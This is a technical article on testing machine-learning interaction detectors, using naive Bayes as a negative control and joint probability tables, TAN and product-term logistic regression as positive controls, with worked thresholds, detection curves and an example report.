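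A game known to be exactly additive would be easy to include. The library can generate artificial games by assigning random payoffs to sets of players. A coalition's value is the sum of the payoffs for the sets it contains. The listed configurations allow sets of up to 5, 15 or 25 players. Limiting each set to one player would produce an additive game, like the one naive Bayes produces under marginal filling.

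### Setting a threshold

Most of these methods have no natural cut-off between noise and interaction. *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020) notes that the H-statistic has no critical values, because its distribution is unknown. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) adds that nobody has established what counts as a strong or weak value, and that the statistic can exceed 1. The noise does not average out to 0 either, because H and Archipelago square their errors. An analyst can use naive Bayes to measure the noise:

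1. Train naive Bayes on the same rows and attributes as the target model, and take the log-odds directly from the classifier.
2. Calculate the correct score for every pair. It is 0 for H, Archipelago, Integrated Hessians and the Shapley indices with baseline or marginal filling. Conditional filling needs its own calculation.
3. Run the detector with the settings intended for the target model. If it uses no random sampling and no surrogate, any difference larger than rounding error indicates a mistake in the set-up.
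4. Otherwise, repeat the run with new random seeds and with naive Bayes refitted to resampled rows. Each time, record the largest difference from the correct score among all pairs.
5. Use the 95th percentile of these largest differences as the reporting threshold.

Recording the largest difference matters because 20 attributes form 190 pairs. With a separate 5% threshold for each pair, an analyst should expect between nine and ten false reports per run. If every pair had independent, normally distributed noise with the standard deviation of 0.275 calculated above, the 5% threshold would be 0.54 for a single pair and about 1.0 for the largest of 190.

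This threshold accounts only for the detector's noise. It also assumes that the log-odds of the two models vary by similar amounts. When attributes are dependent, naive Bayes counts evidence twice and its terms may be too large, which inflates sampling noise and could make the threshold too strict. If the detector is exact, the threshold shrinks to rounding error, and almost any random forest will exceed it because forests fit small interactions by chance.

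To allow for chance interactions, the analyst has to retrain the flexible model on data whose true relationship is additive. Friedman and Popescu do this with a parametric bootstrap. They fit an additive model, use it to generate new outcomes for the original attribute values, and retrain the flexible model on the result. Repeating this shows how large the H-statistic gets when there are no true interactions. They use ten repetitions to estimate its mean and standard deviation, but ten are too few to estimate a 95th percentile.

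Their recipe for classification needs a change if the detector examines log-odds. The recipe draws classes from a probability that is a sum of one-attribute terms, cut off at 0 and 1. Such a model is not additive in log-odds, so it would introduce interactions that the test is supposed to exclude. Drawing each row's class from its naive Bayes probability solves this problem, because the log-odds are then additive by construction.

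*Decomposing Global Feature Effects* proposes a simpler procedure called PINT, which shuffles the outcomes among the rows and retrains the model. With 100 shuffles, an attribute counts as interacting if its score exceeds the 96th smallest of the shuffled scores. In 1,000 simulated datasets where the outcome was pure noise, PINT reported each attribute close to 5% of the time, as intended. When the simulation included a real interaction between attributes 1 and 2, PINT reported the two irrelevant attributes less often as the interaction grew stronger, with the rate falling towards 0. The model mostly fit the real effect instead of noise in the irrelevant attributes, whereas the models trained on shuffled outcomes had only noise to fit.

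PINT also worked in a harder case, in which attribute 3 was a noisy copy of attribute 2 and only attributes 1 and 2 interacted. Over 30 repetitions with 300 or 500 rows, it never reported attribute 3 or the irrelevant attribute 4. The H-statistic was above 0 even for attribute 4, and there was no clear cut-off for excluding it.

But shuffling the outcomes removes the separate effects of the attributes along with the interactions. A model may learn a false interaction because it approximates a strong, curved effect with correlated attributes. Models trained on shuffled outcomes have no such effect to approximate, so the threshold can be too low. The paper acknowledges that PINT can exceed its intended error rate when attributes are strongly dependent and a false effect is easier to learn than the true one. Outcomes generated by an additive model preserve the separate effects, which makes them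 a more relevant comparison. When the attributes are strongly dependent and their effects are roughly linear, logistic regression is a better source of those outcomes than naive Bayes because it does not count the same evidence twice.

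## Adding models with known interactions as positive controls

A detector that never reports an interaction would pass a test on naive Bayes, so an analyst also needs a positive control, a second model in which two attributes are known to interact. Ideally, the two models should be otherwise identical.

### Replacing two likelihoods with one table

The smallest change to naive Bayes that allows an interaction is to replace two of its likelihoods, $P(x_1 \mid y)\,P(x_2 \mid y)$, with a single table for $P(x_1, x_2 \mid y)$. Let the classes be equally common, and let the table depend on a number $d$ between 0 and 1/4:

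| | (1,1) | (1,0) | (0,1) | (0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 1/4 + d | 1/4 − d | 1/4 − d | 1/4 + d |
| Class 0 | 1/4 − d | 1/4 + d | 1/4 + d | 1/4 − d |

The log-odds are $L = \log\frac{1+4d}{1-4d}$ when the two attributes agree and $-L$ when they differ. The mixed difference is therefore $L + L + L + L = 4L$.

| d | Mixed difference | Accuracy of the table | Conditional mutual information (bits) |
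|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.025 | 0.803 | 0.55 | 0.007 |
| 0.05 | 1.622 | 0.60 | 0.029 |
| 0.15 | 5.545 | 0.80 | 0.278 |

At $d = 0$, the model is an ordinary naive Bayes classifier. As $d$ approaches 1/4, it approaches XOR with the classes swapped. The attributes are independent overall, so the interaction gain equals the conditional mutual information. For any $d$ above 0, the pair interacts under all three definitions: class-conditional dependence, interaction gain and non-additivity.

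As with XOR, naive Bayes learns nothing from data drawn from this table, because all its terms are 0 whatever the value of $d$. No other probabilities would let it produce the rule "class 1 if the attributes agree". Varando, Bielza and Larrañaga (2015) prove in *Decision Boundary for Discrete Bayesian Network Classifiers* that naive Bayes can produce a two-class rule if and only if the rule follows the sign of a sum of one-attribute terms, which this rule does not.

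The table also gives each detector a correct value to reproduce, which is a stricter test than whether it reports the pair. For $d = 0.15$ and the log-odds as output, these values are:

| Measure | Correct value |
|---|---|
| Archipelago, case (1,1) and baseline (0,0) | 5.545² = 30.7 |
| Shapley interaction indices, case (1,1) | 1.386 |
| H-statistic | 1 |
| Average log-odds in class 1, before and after shuffling | 0.832 and 0 |

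The Shapley value is the same under marginal and conditional filling because the two attributes are independent when the class is unknown.

### Giving the attributes separate effects

On these data naive Bayes is an easy negative control, because it has no separate effects that a bad detector could mistake for an interaction. The same change works from other starting probabilities. Take the 0.8 and 0.2 of the running example, with equally common classes, and shift the cells by 0.02:

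| | (1,1) | (1,0) or (0,1) | (0,0) | Mixed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.06 | |
| Class 0 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.62 | |
| Log-odds of the table | 3.497 | −0.251 | −2.335 | 1.664 |
| Log-odds of naive Bayes | 2.773 | 0 | −2.773 | 0 |

Each attribute still equals 1 with probability 0.8 in class 1 and 0.2 in class 0, so naive Bayes learns the usual terms. Both models now have strong separate effects, but only the table has an interaction.

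The two tables show how much the separate effects in the H-statistic's denominator can change its value. In the first table, $H$ is 1 for every $d$ above 0, because the whole joint effect is interaction, however small. In the second, $H$ is only 0.16, although the mixed difference is twice as large as in the first table at $d = 0.025$. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) derives exactly when the denominator of $H^2$ reverses the order of two pairs in this way. In its tests on boosted trees trained on twelve functions with known interactions, ranking by $H^2$ put 48% of the true pairs in the top 15, and ranking by the numerator alone put 88% there. An analyst who tried only the first table would see $H = 1$ and conclude that the statistic was very sensitive.

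### A table that ASTRID can miss

The first table is also a problem for ASTRID, for a different reason. At $d = 0.15$, a classifier that learns the table is right in 80% of cases. Shuffling removes the interaction from the training rows, so the retrained classifier can fit only chance differences between the classes. It still predicts a class for each of the four combinations, and sometimes these differences produce the original rule. ASTRID doesn't shuffle the test rows, so the retrained classifier is then also right in 80% of cases, and the p-value formula counts the tie.

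With equal numbers of training rows in the two classes, the probability of a chance match is about 0.11 on average. It varies between datasets because shuffling preserves any chance imbalance in the separate attributes. The probability exceeds 0.05 in about 57% of datasets, and ASTRID then accepts the split and misses the interaction. Adding training rows doesn't help, because the prediction depends on which class has the higher count, not on the size of the difference. Test 2 avoids the problem by shuffling the test rows as well, so a rule that matched by chance is right only half the time.

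A third attribute that is informative on its own solves the problem for ASTRID. Suppose it equals 1 with probability 0.7 in class 1 and 0.3 in class 0, so that its term is ±0.847. With enough training rows, the retrained classifier follows this attribute and is right in 70% of cases, while the original still follows the pair and is right in 80%. (The artificial dataset that Henelius and colleagues used has an attribute of this kind.)

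The third attribute also limits what ASTRID can detect. If $d$ is below 0.1, $L$ is smaller than 0.847, so the interaction never changes a predicted label and accuracy is 70% with or without it. A weaker third attribute would lower this limit, but the classifier would need more rows to learn it reliably.

### Drawing a detection curve

A single positive control shows that a detector can find one interaction of one size. Varying $d$ shows how large an interaction must be for the detector to find it. For each value of $d$, the analyst generates several hundred datasets, trains the model and runs the detector on each, and records the share in which the detector reports the pair. Plotting this share against $d$ gives a detection curve. With 400 datasets per point, a share near 90% has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points.

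The curve's value at $d = 0$ is the false-positive rate. The threshold has to be the same at every point and should come from the naive Bayes control. Otherwise, an analyst could raise the curve at larger $d$ by lowering the threshold and overlook the increase in false positives at $d = 0$.

For a simple detector, the curve can be calculated by hand. The detector counts the rows in each of the eight cells (four combinations in each class), estimates the mixed difference from the logarithms of the counts, and reports the pair if the estimate is far enough from 0. With $n$ rows split equally between the classes, the standard error at $d = 0$ is about $8/\sqrt{n}$. For 1,000 rows this is 0.253, so a 5% false-positive rate requires a threshold of 0.496.

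| d | Mixed difference | Detected with 250 rows | Detected with 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.0125 | 0.400 | 12% | 35% |
| 0.025 | 0.803 | 36% | 89% |
| 0.05 | 1.622 | 89% | Nearly 100% |

With a quarter of the rows, the interaction has to be about twice as large for the same chance of detection.

Ojala and Garriga analysed the power of Test 2, the probability of a significant result when a dependence is real, and found it was about 90% at a correlation of 0.2 with roughly 1,000 rows. In the joint table, the correlation is $4d$ in class 1 and $-4d$ in class 0, so 0.2 corresponds to $d = 0.05$. This is only a rough guide, because power also depends on the classifier and on how the attributes are distributed. If Test 2 misses an interaction at $d = 0.01$ with 1,000 rows, the sample is probably too small. Frequent misses at $d = 0.15$ with the same number of rows would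 suggest a mistake in the set-up.

It is worth drawing the curve twice for detectors that query a trained model. In the first version, the detector receives the exact table. In the second, it receives a random forest, or whatever kind of model the analyst wants to study, trained on rows from the table. If the detector finds the interaction in the table but not in the forest, the forest may never have learned it. (Whether trained networks learn planted rules at all is a separate question.)

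The curve must also include any correction for testing many pairs. A few hundred refits cannot produce the very small p-values that such a correction may require. Gao and Sun calculate that reporting three interactions among the 1,225 pairs of 50 attributes would take about 63,000 refits under their correction. A curve for a single pair with 250 shuffles would greatly overstate the power of a search over that many pairs.

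### Tree-augmented naive Bayes and product terms

*Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Friedman, Geiger and Goldszmidt, 1997) extends naive Bayes in a similar way. In its tree-augmented naive Bayes (TAN), the probability of each attribute may depend on the class and at most one other attribute. With two attributes, this is the joint table, since $P(x_1 \mid y)\,P(x_2 \mid x_1, y) = P(x_1, x_2 \mid y)$. In a medical dataset the paper uses as an example, the model links glucose and insulin. An unusual glucose value may be unsurprising if the insulin value is also unusual, but naive Bayes treats the two values as independent given the class.

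TAN calculates the conditional mutual information of every pair of attributes, then selects the links that connect all the attributes in a tree with the largest possible total. A link in a fitted TAN does not prove an interaction, because a tree on 20 attributes always has 19 links, even if the attributes are conditionally independent and every estimate reflects chance.

A real dependence does not guarantee one either. Friedman and colleagues write that a link implies that one attribute's influence on the assessment of the class depends on the other. But for binary attributes the mixed difference is

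$$\Delta = \log\frac{P(1,1 \mid 1)\,P(0,0 \mid 1)}{P(1,0 \mid 1)\,P(0,1 \mid 1)} - \log\frac{P(1,1 \mid 0)\,P(0,0 \mid 0)}{P(1,0 \mid 0)\,P(0,1 \mid 0)}$$

where the number after each bar is the class. If both classes give probability 0.4 to (1,1) and (0,0) and 0.1 to the other two combinations, the conditional mutual information is 0.278 bits and TAN would link the pair. Yet the two logarithms cancel, so there is no interaction in the log-odds. An analyst who uses TAN as a positive control should calculate $\Delta$ from its fitted tables.

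This formula can control dependence and interaction separately. The cells shift by $d_1$ in class 1 and by $d_0$ in class 0, with the same sign pattern in both. Equal shifts produce dependence without an interaction, and opposite shifts produce the original table. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) also vary the dependence between attributes and the weight of the interaction separately in the synthetic data for *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*.

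TAN can't represent a three-way XOR. Varando and colleagues cite a proof that a Bayesian network in which each attribute depends on at most $k$ others, including the class, cannot represent an XOR of $k+1$ attributes, and for TAN $k$ is 2. An eight-cell table for each class can represent a similar pattern. In class 1, each combination with an even number of 1s has probability $1/8 + d$ and each of the others has probability $1/8 - d$. In class 0, the signs are reversed. Any two of the three attributes are then independent within each class, so this control tests whether a detector can find interactions that involve three attributes at once.

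Logistic regression with a product term can also serve as a positive control. Its log-odds are $b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + b_{12}x_1x_2$, and the mixed difference is $b_{12}$ when the attributes are coded 0 and 1. The joint table corresponds to $b_0 = L$, $b_1 = b_2 = -2L$ and $b_{12} = 4L$. If the attributes are coded −1 and 1, the same classifier has log-odds of $L\,x_1x_2$ and no separate terms. The coefficients $b_1$ and $b_2$ therefore depend on the coding and are poor evidence that an attribute has an effect of its own.

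### Knowing the interactions in the model or only in the data

In all these examples, the analyst can calculate the interaction directly from the model. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, do this on a larger scale. They generate random formulas that are sums of terms, and they control the number of terms, the number of attributes in each term and the number of attributes with no effect. They also train models with this structure, such as sums of small neural networks that each receive only some of the attributes. Attributes that never enter the same network cannot interact (before any link function), but those that share a network might not interact either, because the network may have learned a plain sum.

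Other tests build interactions into the data, and the model has to learn them. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017) used ten synthetic functions, F1 to F10, that later papers have adopted. F8, for example, includes the product $x_1x_2$ and the term $2^{x_3+x_5+x_6}$. For each function, Tsang, Cheng and Liu generated 30,000 rows, used a third of them for training and compared detectors on the results.

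Their own method, Neural Interaction Detection (NID), examines the network's weights. Attributes can interact only if they feed into a common hidden unit, so NID gives a pair the strength

$$\omega(\{i,j\}) = \sum_r z_r \min\left(|W_{ri}|, |W_{rj}|\right)$$

where $W_{ri}$ is the weight from attribute $i$ to hidden unit $r$ in the first layer, and $z_r$ measures the influence of that unit on the output, calculated from the absolute values of the later weights. The smaller of the two weights counts because a unit that ignores one attribute cannot combine it with another.

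Tsang and colleagues measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that an interacting pair scores higher than a non-interacting pair. NID averaged 0.92 over the ten functions. Additive Groves, which compares tree models with and without an interaction, averaged 0.87. RuleFit, the parent method of the H-statistic, averaged 0.764, and classical analysis of variance averaged 0.721.

These scores combine NID's errors with the networks' errors, because the networks may not have learned the true functions. On F4, NID's AUC rose from 0.85 to 0.996 when the network had separate parts for single-attribute effects. Without them, the network had represented some of those effects as interactions. On F6, adding the separate parts lowered the AUC from 0.98 to 0.70, because the network largely replaced the three-way interaction $\sqrt{x_8^2+x_9^2+x_{10}^2}$ with a sum of parabolas, one for each attribute.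 NID then gave that interaction a low score, which counts as an error about the data but may describe the network accurately.

NID can also report an interaction that a network does not have. A hidden unit with the common ReLU activation returns its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For attributes that equal 0 or 1, the network

$$-4.159 + 2.773\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$$

gives exactly the naive Bayes log-odds of the running example with a prior of 0.2. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ is never negative, so the unit never cuts it off and the output is additive. NID nonetheless assigns the pair a strength of $2.773 \times 1 = 2.773$. Tsang and colleagues acknowledge that a shared hidden unit creates an interaction in most cases but not all. Here the naive Bayes control catches an exception that a benchmark based only on planted interactions would miss.

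| Control | What the analyst knows |
|---|---|
| Joint table with a chosen $d$ | The interaction in the model and in data drawn from it |
| Fitted TAN | The interaction in the model, after calculating $\Delta$ from its tables |
| Logistic regression with a product term | The interaction in the model, from its coefficient |
| Carmichael and Scheirer's random formulas | The interactions in the model |
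| Their trained models | Which attributes cannot interact |
| F1 to F10 with a trained network | The interactions in the data-generating function only |

If a detector needs only predictions, the analyst can give it the formula of F1 or F10 directly, and the last row no longer applies. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* compares the true function with trained models for eight functions, including an additive one and an XOR. On the true functions, a Shapley interaction index called k-SII gave exactly 0 to every pair that did not interact. When models were trained on 3,000 noisy rows from the additive function, its largest false score was 0.042 standard deviations of the output for random forests, 0.038 for boosted trees and 0.012 for neural networks. These false scores probably come from small interactions that the models learned, since k-SII gave none on the true function.

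### Recent benchmarks

Gao and Sun's synthetic tests include a matched pair of functions, much like naive Bayes and the joint table. The "sparse" function has three planted products, $1.5x_0x_1 + x_2x_3 + 0.75x_4x_5$, plus separate effects of three other attributes. The "additive" function keeps only the separate effects. Each dataset has 20,000 rows and, in the results below, 50 attributes. Their method, LENS, trains two models on different rows and reports a pair of attributes only if the second model reproduces the interaction found in the first at a meaningful strength.

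| Method, with boosted trees | Additive: runs with a false report | Sparse: planted pairs found | Sparse: share of reports that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| LENS | 10% | 100% | 1% |
| DIAMOND | 90% | 93% | 18% |
| H² with a threshold from refits | 100% | 100% | 96% |

DIAMOND compares each attribute with an artificial copy that carries no signal. All three methods do well if judged only on whether they find the planted pairs. $H^2$ found them all, but it listed 74 pairs on average, and only three of those were real.

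Correlated attributes were much harder. In another test, only $x_0$ and $x_1$ interacted, but the data also included a noisy copy of each. With boosted trees, LENS reported the true pair and two false ones in 19 of 20 runs. According to Gao and Sun, the trees had learned these false pairs, at about a seventh of the true pair's strength, so LENS described the model correctly. With neural networks, LENS almost always reported the true pair alone. Heiß and colleagues found that SAILS correctly classified a noise attribute as non-interacting even though it was strongly correlated with the attribute under study.

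Gao and Sun also found problems with the labels of F1 to F10. Of the 104 pairs labelled as interacting in the benchmark, 40 have an interaction smaller than 2% of the function's standard deviation. Two of these do not interact at all, because attributes in this version range from 0 to 1, which makes the relevant terms additive. For example, the absolute value of a sum is just the sum if no attribute can be negative. LENS with boosted trees found 62% of all the labelled pairs but 91% of those above the 2% threshold. Without the strength of each planted interaction, a reader couldn't tell whether the 62% reflects a weak detector or many negligible interactions among the labels.

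*LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) built a benchmark from language models' answers to questions about 10,000 fictional people in India. The benchmark tests methods for finding combinations of identities, such as gender and sexual orientation, that a model treats differently than the separate identities would predict. Its construction kept the separate effect of every identity, removed all interactions and then added new ones of known size.

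Many audits flag a combination of identities if its answers are further from the average than those of either identity alone. Two separate effects that add up are enough to meet this criterion. With no interactions planted, it flagged an average of 66.1 of the 738 combinations when its significance test shuffled the identity labels. Addis, the method Rahul and colleagues propose, compares each combination with an additive model's prediction, and it flagged 0.09 on average.

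They also planted interactions of two sizes in two directions. An interaction could push the answers further along the path of the separate effects or at a right angle to it. Both methods in this comparison used a significance test that preserves the separate effects:

| Planted size (residual standard deviations) | Direction | Usual criterion | Addis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Along the separate effects | 43% | 38% |
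| 0.4 | At a right angle | 0% | 53% |
| 0.8 | Along the separate effects | 93% | 90% |
| 0.8 | At a right angle | 35% | 97% |

A detection curve drawn only for the first direction would make the two methods look equally good. The joint table has a similar limitation, because increasing $d$ strengthens the interaction without changing its shape. An analyst who expects other shapes, such as an effect that appears only when both attributes are high, should plant those too.

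## Reading a pass and a failure

When a detector finds no interactions in naive Bayes, the result supports only the conclusion that the detector rarely reports false interactions on similar data with the same number of attributes, the same output and the same settings. It does not show that the detector would find a real interaction, or that the data contain no interactions.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an example from physics of how little a pass can mean. A good simplified description of a physical system should predict its own future without using the full description. One description the paper tests replaces every state of the system with 0. It predicts that the next value will be 0, which is always right, and it passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems although it contains no information about the systems. It failed a second test, which required the description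 to preserve quantities chosen in advance, on all 129.

Some passes do not measure the false-report rate. With ASTRID, or with Archipelago on log-odds, the correct result for naive Bayes follows from algebra, so a pass shows only that the software handles this input properly. That check is useful because it would expose a mistake such as miscounted ties. But it does not estimate how often ASTRID would report a false pair for a support vector machine, whose accuracy varies from one shuffle to the next.

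### What a high p-value leaves open

Ojala and Garriga give three possible reasons for a high p-value in Test 2:

- The attributes are independent within each class.
- They depend on each other, but in a way that does not help to separate the classes, like height and shoe size when a coin toss decides the class.
- The dependence would help, but the classifier cannot exploit it, as with naive Bayes on XOR data.

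Naive Bayes cannot use a dependence between features, so a high p-value from it is no evidence that the data lack one. The scikit-learn documentation page *Test with permutations the significance of a classification score* has a similar caution about the test that shuffles class labels. A high p-value may mean only that the classifier could not use the structure in the data, and a more suitable classifier might give a low one.

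This is why Henelius and colleagues call naive Bayes "a poor test statistic" for finding structure in data. It leads to Type II errors, which are failures to detect a real effect. ASTRID selects the finest grouping that it cannot reject, so a classifier that misses interactions tends to make it choose too many groups. With naive Bayes, separating all four attributes of the artificial data has a p-value of 1.000. This is not strong support for that grouping, which is wrong, because a p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

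Stronger classifiers reduce the problem but don't remove it. On a dataset of credit card applications, Henelius and colleagues found a group of four interacting attributes with a support vector machine (p = 0.04 in Test 2) and none with a random forest (p = 0.19). The forest's result alone would have been poor evidence that the attributes are independent. In their poster on GoldenEye, they write that its groupings "represent the interaction between the classifier and the data".

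### True to the model or true to the data

An analyst may want to know what a model does or what the world is like, and the same explanation may not be right for both. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) study this choice for Shapley values in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* by comparing marginal with conditional filling.

In one experiment, they trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input. Marginal filling gave it no credit, while conditional filling gave it some because the index is correlated with the inputs. That credit is wrong as a description of the model's formula, but it could be useful to someone who suspects that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute its designers left out.

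Of two further experiments, one favours marginal filling and the other conditional filling. In the first, Chen and colleagues used a model of loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's attributes by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their averages. The ranking from marginal filling reduced the predicted log-odds of default far more, so it would be more useful to an applicant who wants to change this particular model's prediction. In the second, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to select a few attributes from a correlated group. Conditional filling found more of the 40 genes because it gave credit to relevant genes that the lasso had left out.

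The result "no interactions" is true to the naive Bayes model, while the score of −0.998 from conditional filling is true to the data. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) attributes the variety of Shapley values partly to differences in how they use the model and the training data. A pass with marginal filling therefore does not validate a later run with conditional filling, even if both use the same software.

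### How much zero false reports is worth

Suppose a detector makes a false report in a share $r$ of trials. The probability that $n$ independent trials produce none is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

$$r_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 45 trials, the bound on the false-report rate is 6.4%. A detector with that rate would still complete 45 trials without a false report one time in twenty.

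| Independent trials | False reports | Upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 25.9% |
| 45 | 0 | 6.4% |
| 45 | 1 | 10.1% |
| 59 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |

A low bound applies only to the kind of false report that the control could have provoked. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* demonstrates this with features extracted from language models by a sparse autoencoder, a tool for breaking a neural network's activity into simpler parts. The test under study links a feature to a word if the feature is active on that word more than four times as often as the word's frequency would predict. It rejected all 16 meaningless artificial features. By the formula above, 16 trials without a false report allow a false-report rate of up to 17%, and these trials were hardly independent because they repeated four constructions in four settings.

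The paper then tested the real features with the strongest links by removing each from the model. If a feature contributes specifically to a word, removing it should harm predictions of that word more than other predictions. This happened for 45% of the features, compared with 0.5% of matched controls. The removal test may have missed some real cases among the other 55%. Even so, rejecting every null case did not establish what the accepted features do.

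### Why 45 pairs are not 45 trials

In a single run on naive Bayes with ten attributes, the 45 pairs are not independent trials. They share the same training rows, fitted terms and often the same background rows, and each attribute belongs to nine pairs, so one unlucky sample or wrong setting can affect many pairs at once. In the extreme case, an error produces false reports for every pair or for none. The run then counts as a single trial, and the formula gives an upper bound of 95%.

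Counting each model as one trial is safer. For each model, the analyst simulates new data, retrains naive Bayes with a new random seed, and records a false report if the detector flags any pair. If 45 models produce no false reports, the upper bound on the rate per model is 6.4%. A rate of 6.4% per pair would be much worse because it would produce about three false reports per ten-attribute model on average.

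If a detector tests 45 pairs independently at the 5% level without correcting for multiple testing, the probability of at least one false report is $1 - 0.95^{45}$, or 90%. The dead salmon's apparent responses came from the same mistake. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces it with a language model whose weights are random. The paper compares many components of the model's activity with the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews, and some correlations have p-values below 0.05. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) warns of the same problem when researchers test 512 interventions without a correction. At the 5% level, about 26 would look significant by chance.

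The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% cut-off by the number of tests, which gives 0.0011 for 45 pairs. It keeps the probability of any false report at or below 5% even if the tests depend on each other. But with 250 shuffles the smallest possible p-value is 0.004, so a detector would pass the naive Bayes control only because it could never report anything. It needs at least 899 shuffles per test to reach the corrected cut-off.

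Other detectors limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of their reports that are false. *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (2024) introduces DIAMOND, which does this after removing single-attribute effects from the interaction scores. On naive Bayes every report is false, so the share is 1 whenever the detector reports anything, and the false discovery rate equals the probability that it does. A detector with a target of 20% may report a pair in one naive Bayes run out of five and still meet its target, so an analyst should not call a single such run a failure.

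An analyst cannot test a threshold on the same runs used to set it. If the threshold is the highest score in 45 naive Bayes runs, none of those runs can exceed it, so only new runs can provide evidence about the false-report rate.

### Finding the cause of a failure

When a detector reports interactions in naive Bayes, the expected answer may be wrong rather than the detector. The analyst should therefore check the possible causes in the following order, with the detector's own errors last.

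| Possible cause | Check | What confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Output scale | Calculate the score for probabilities or labels by formula, then rerun on log-odds | The old score matches the calculation (a mixed difference of 0.415 in the running example), and the new score is 0 |
| Definition | Replace naive Bayes with a classifier that gives every case the same output | The score does not change, so it measures the data |
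| Shuffled test rows | Shuffle only the training rows and retrain | The error returns exactly to its original value (from 0.259 to 0 in the six-row example) |
| Filling-in of absent attributes | Switch to marginal filling, with the same background rows for every set | The score changes from the value calculated for conditional filling (−0.998) to 0 |
| Noise | Use new seeds, then four times as many background rows | Scores scatter around 0 and their spread halves (from 0.275 to 0.138) |
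| Fault in the method or software | Work through a two-attribute case by hand | The error persists with more rows, and one step of the calculation accounts for it |

The order matters because more data cannot correct a wrong expectation. An analyst who treats a score of 0.415 as noise and repeats the run a thousand times will only measure 0.415 more precisely. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly distinguishes estimation error from a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim. Problems of scale, definition and filling are mismatches, and in those cases the detector may have correctly measured a different quantity from the one the analyst intended.

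Two of the checks need adjusting for particular methods. GoldenEye never retrains the classifier, so the analyst has to replace fidelity with the average log-odds in each class. The H-statistic cannot be negative, so its scores should shrink towards 0 as the number of rows grows, rather than scatter around 0.

If an error survives the first five checks, a second, independently written program can help locate it. If only one of the two programs gives the wrong score, the likely cause is a programming mistake. If both give the same wrong score, the method itself is probably at fault, as when NID reports a pair for an additive network.

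A surrogate can also fail because several incompatible explanations fit equally well, which the Dead Salmons paper calls non-identifiability. In the earlier case of a copied attribute, more rows of the same kind will not separate the sum from the pure interaction, but giving the surrogate naive Bayes's outputs for (1,0) and (0,1) will separate them, because the two formulas give different values there.

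Several causes may be present at once, so the analyst should rerun the control after each correction and compare the new score with the correct one. Once the scores agree, the analyst needs to do a final set of new runs, because settings that were changed until naive Bayes passed may suit only the earlier runs.

### Combining the two controls

The negative control becomes much more informative next to a positive one.

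| Naive Bayes | Positive control | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No report | Interaction found | The detector is usable for interactions of the size and shape tested |
| No report | Interaction missed | An empty result for the target model is uninformative; try a larger interaction or more rows |
| Report | Interaction found | Reports on the target model are weak evidence until the analyst finds and corrects the cause |
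| Report | Interaction missed | Do not use the detector; check for mislabeled columns or swapped models |

A detector that reports interactions in both controls can still provide evidence when it reports none. The detector in the earlier example, with report rates of 90% and 60%, reports none for 10% of models with an interaction and 40% of those without. An analyst who initially put the probability of an interaction at 50% should lower it to 20% after an empty result.

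A miss in the positive control may come from a step before the detector. In the physics experiments of *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, the combined tests accepted all 24 correct descriptions when the researchers supplied them. When a program had to estimate the descriptions from data, the tests accepted 17 of 24. This is why the positive control is run on both an exact table and a trained model.

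### An example report

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a boosted-tree model uses an interaction between age and blood pressure to predict a disease. The data cover 1,000 patients and ten binary attributes. The results below are invented, but the bounds follow from them.

The analyst first tries the detector on the two-attribute running example, for the case (1,1). Averaged over many seeds, the score is 0.216 instead of 0. With probabilities as the output, marginal filling should give 0.8 − 0.392 − 0.392 + 0.2 = 0.216, so the software must be reading probabilities. After the analyst switches it to log-odds, the scores scatter around 0. The report on the main runs could then look like this:

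| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the model combine age and blood pressure for a patient whose ten attributes all equal 1? |
| Definition and output | Non-additivity of the log-odds |
| Detector | Shapley interaction index with marginal filling and 100 new background rows for each set |
| Correct answer for naive Bayes | 0 for all 45 pairs |
| Threshold | 0.54, the 95th percentile of the largest absolute score in 200 separate naive Bayes runs |
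| Negative control | 45 new naive Bayes models, each with new simulated data; false reports in 1 (upper bound 10.1%) |
| Positive control | 45 new models with a joint table for one pair, $d = 0.1$ and a correct score of 0.847; pair found in 41 (lower bound 80.8%) |
| Correction made | Output changed from probabilities to log-odds before the main runs |
| Result for the boosted trees | Age and blood pressure score 0.92; no other pair exceeds the threshold |
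| Verdict | Evidence that the model combines the two attributes for this patient |

The two bounds imply that a report is at least 0.808/0.101 = 8 times as likely when the model has an interaction of the tested size as when it has none. (Each bound has 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence.) An analyst who gave the interaction a 50% chance before a report could raise that to about 89% afterward. Because the false-report rate covers all 45 pairs, an analyst who searched every pair and picked the highest score could use the same calculation for whether the model has any such interaction.

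This result accurately describes the model, but it does not establish that age and blood pressure jointly affect the disease, because the trees may have learned the combination from a chance pattern in 1,000 patients. If the pair had scored 0.3 and no other pair had exceeded the threshold, the analyst could have lowered the estimate from 50% to about 18%, but only for interactions at least as large as the planted one. The method could easily have missed a smaller interaction.

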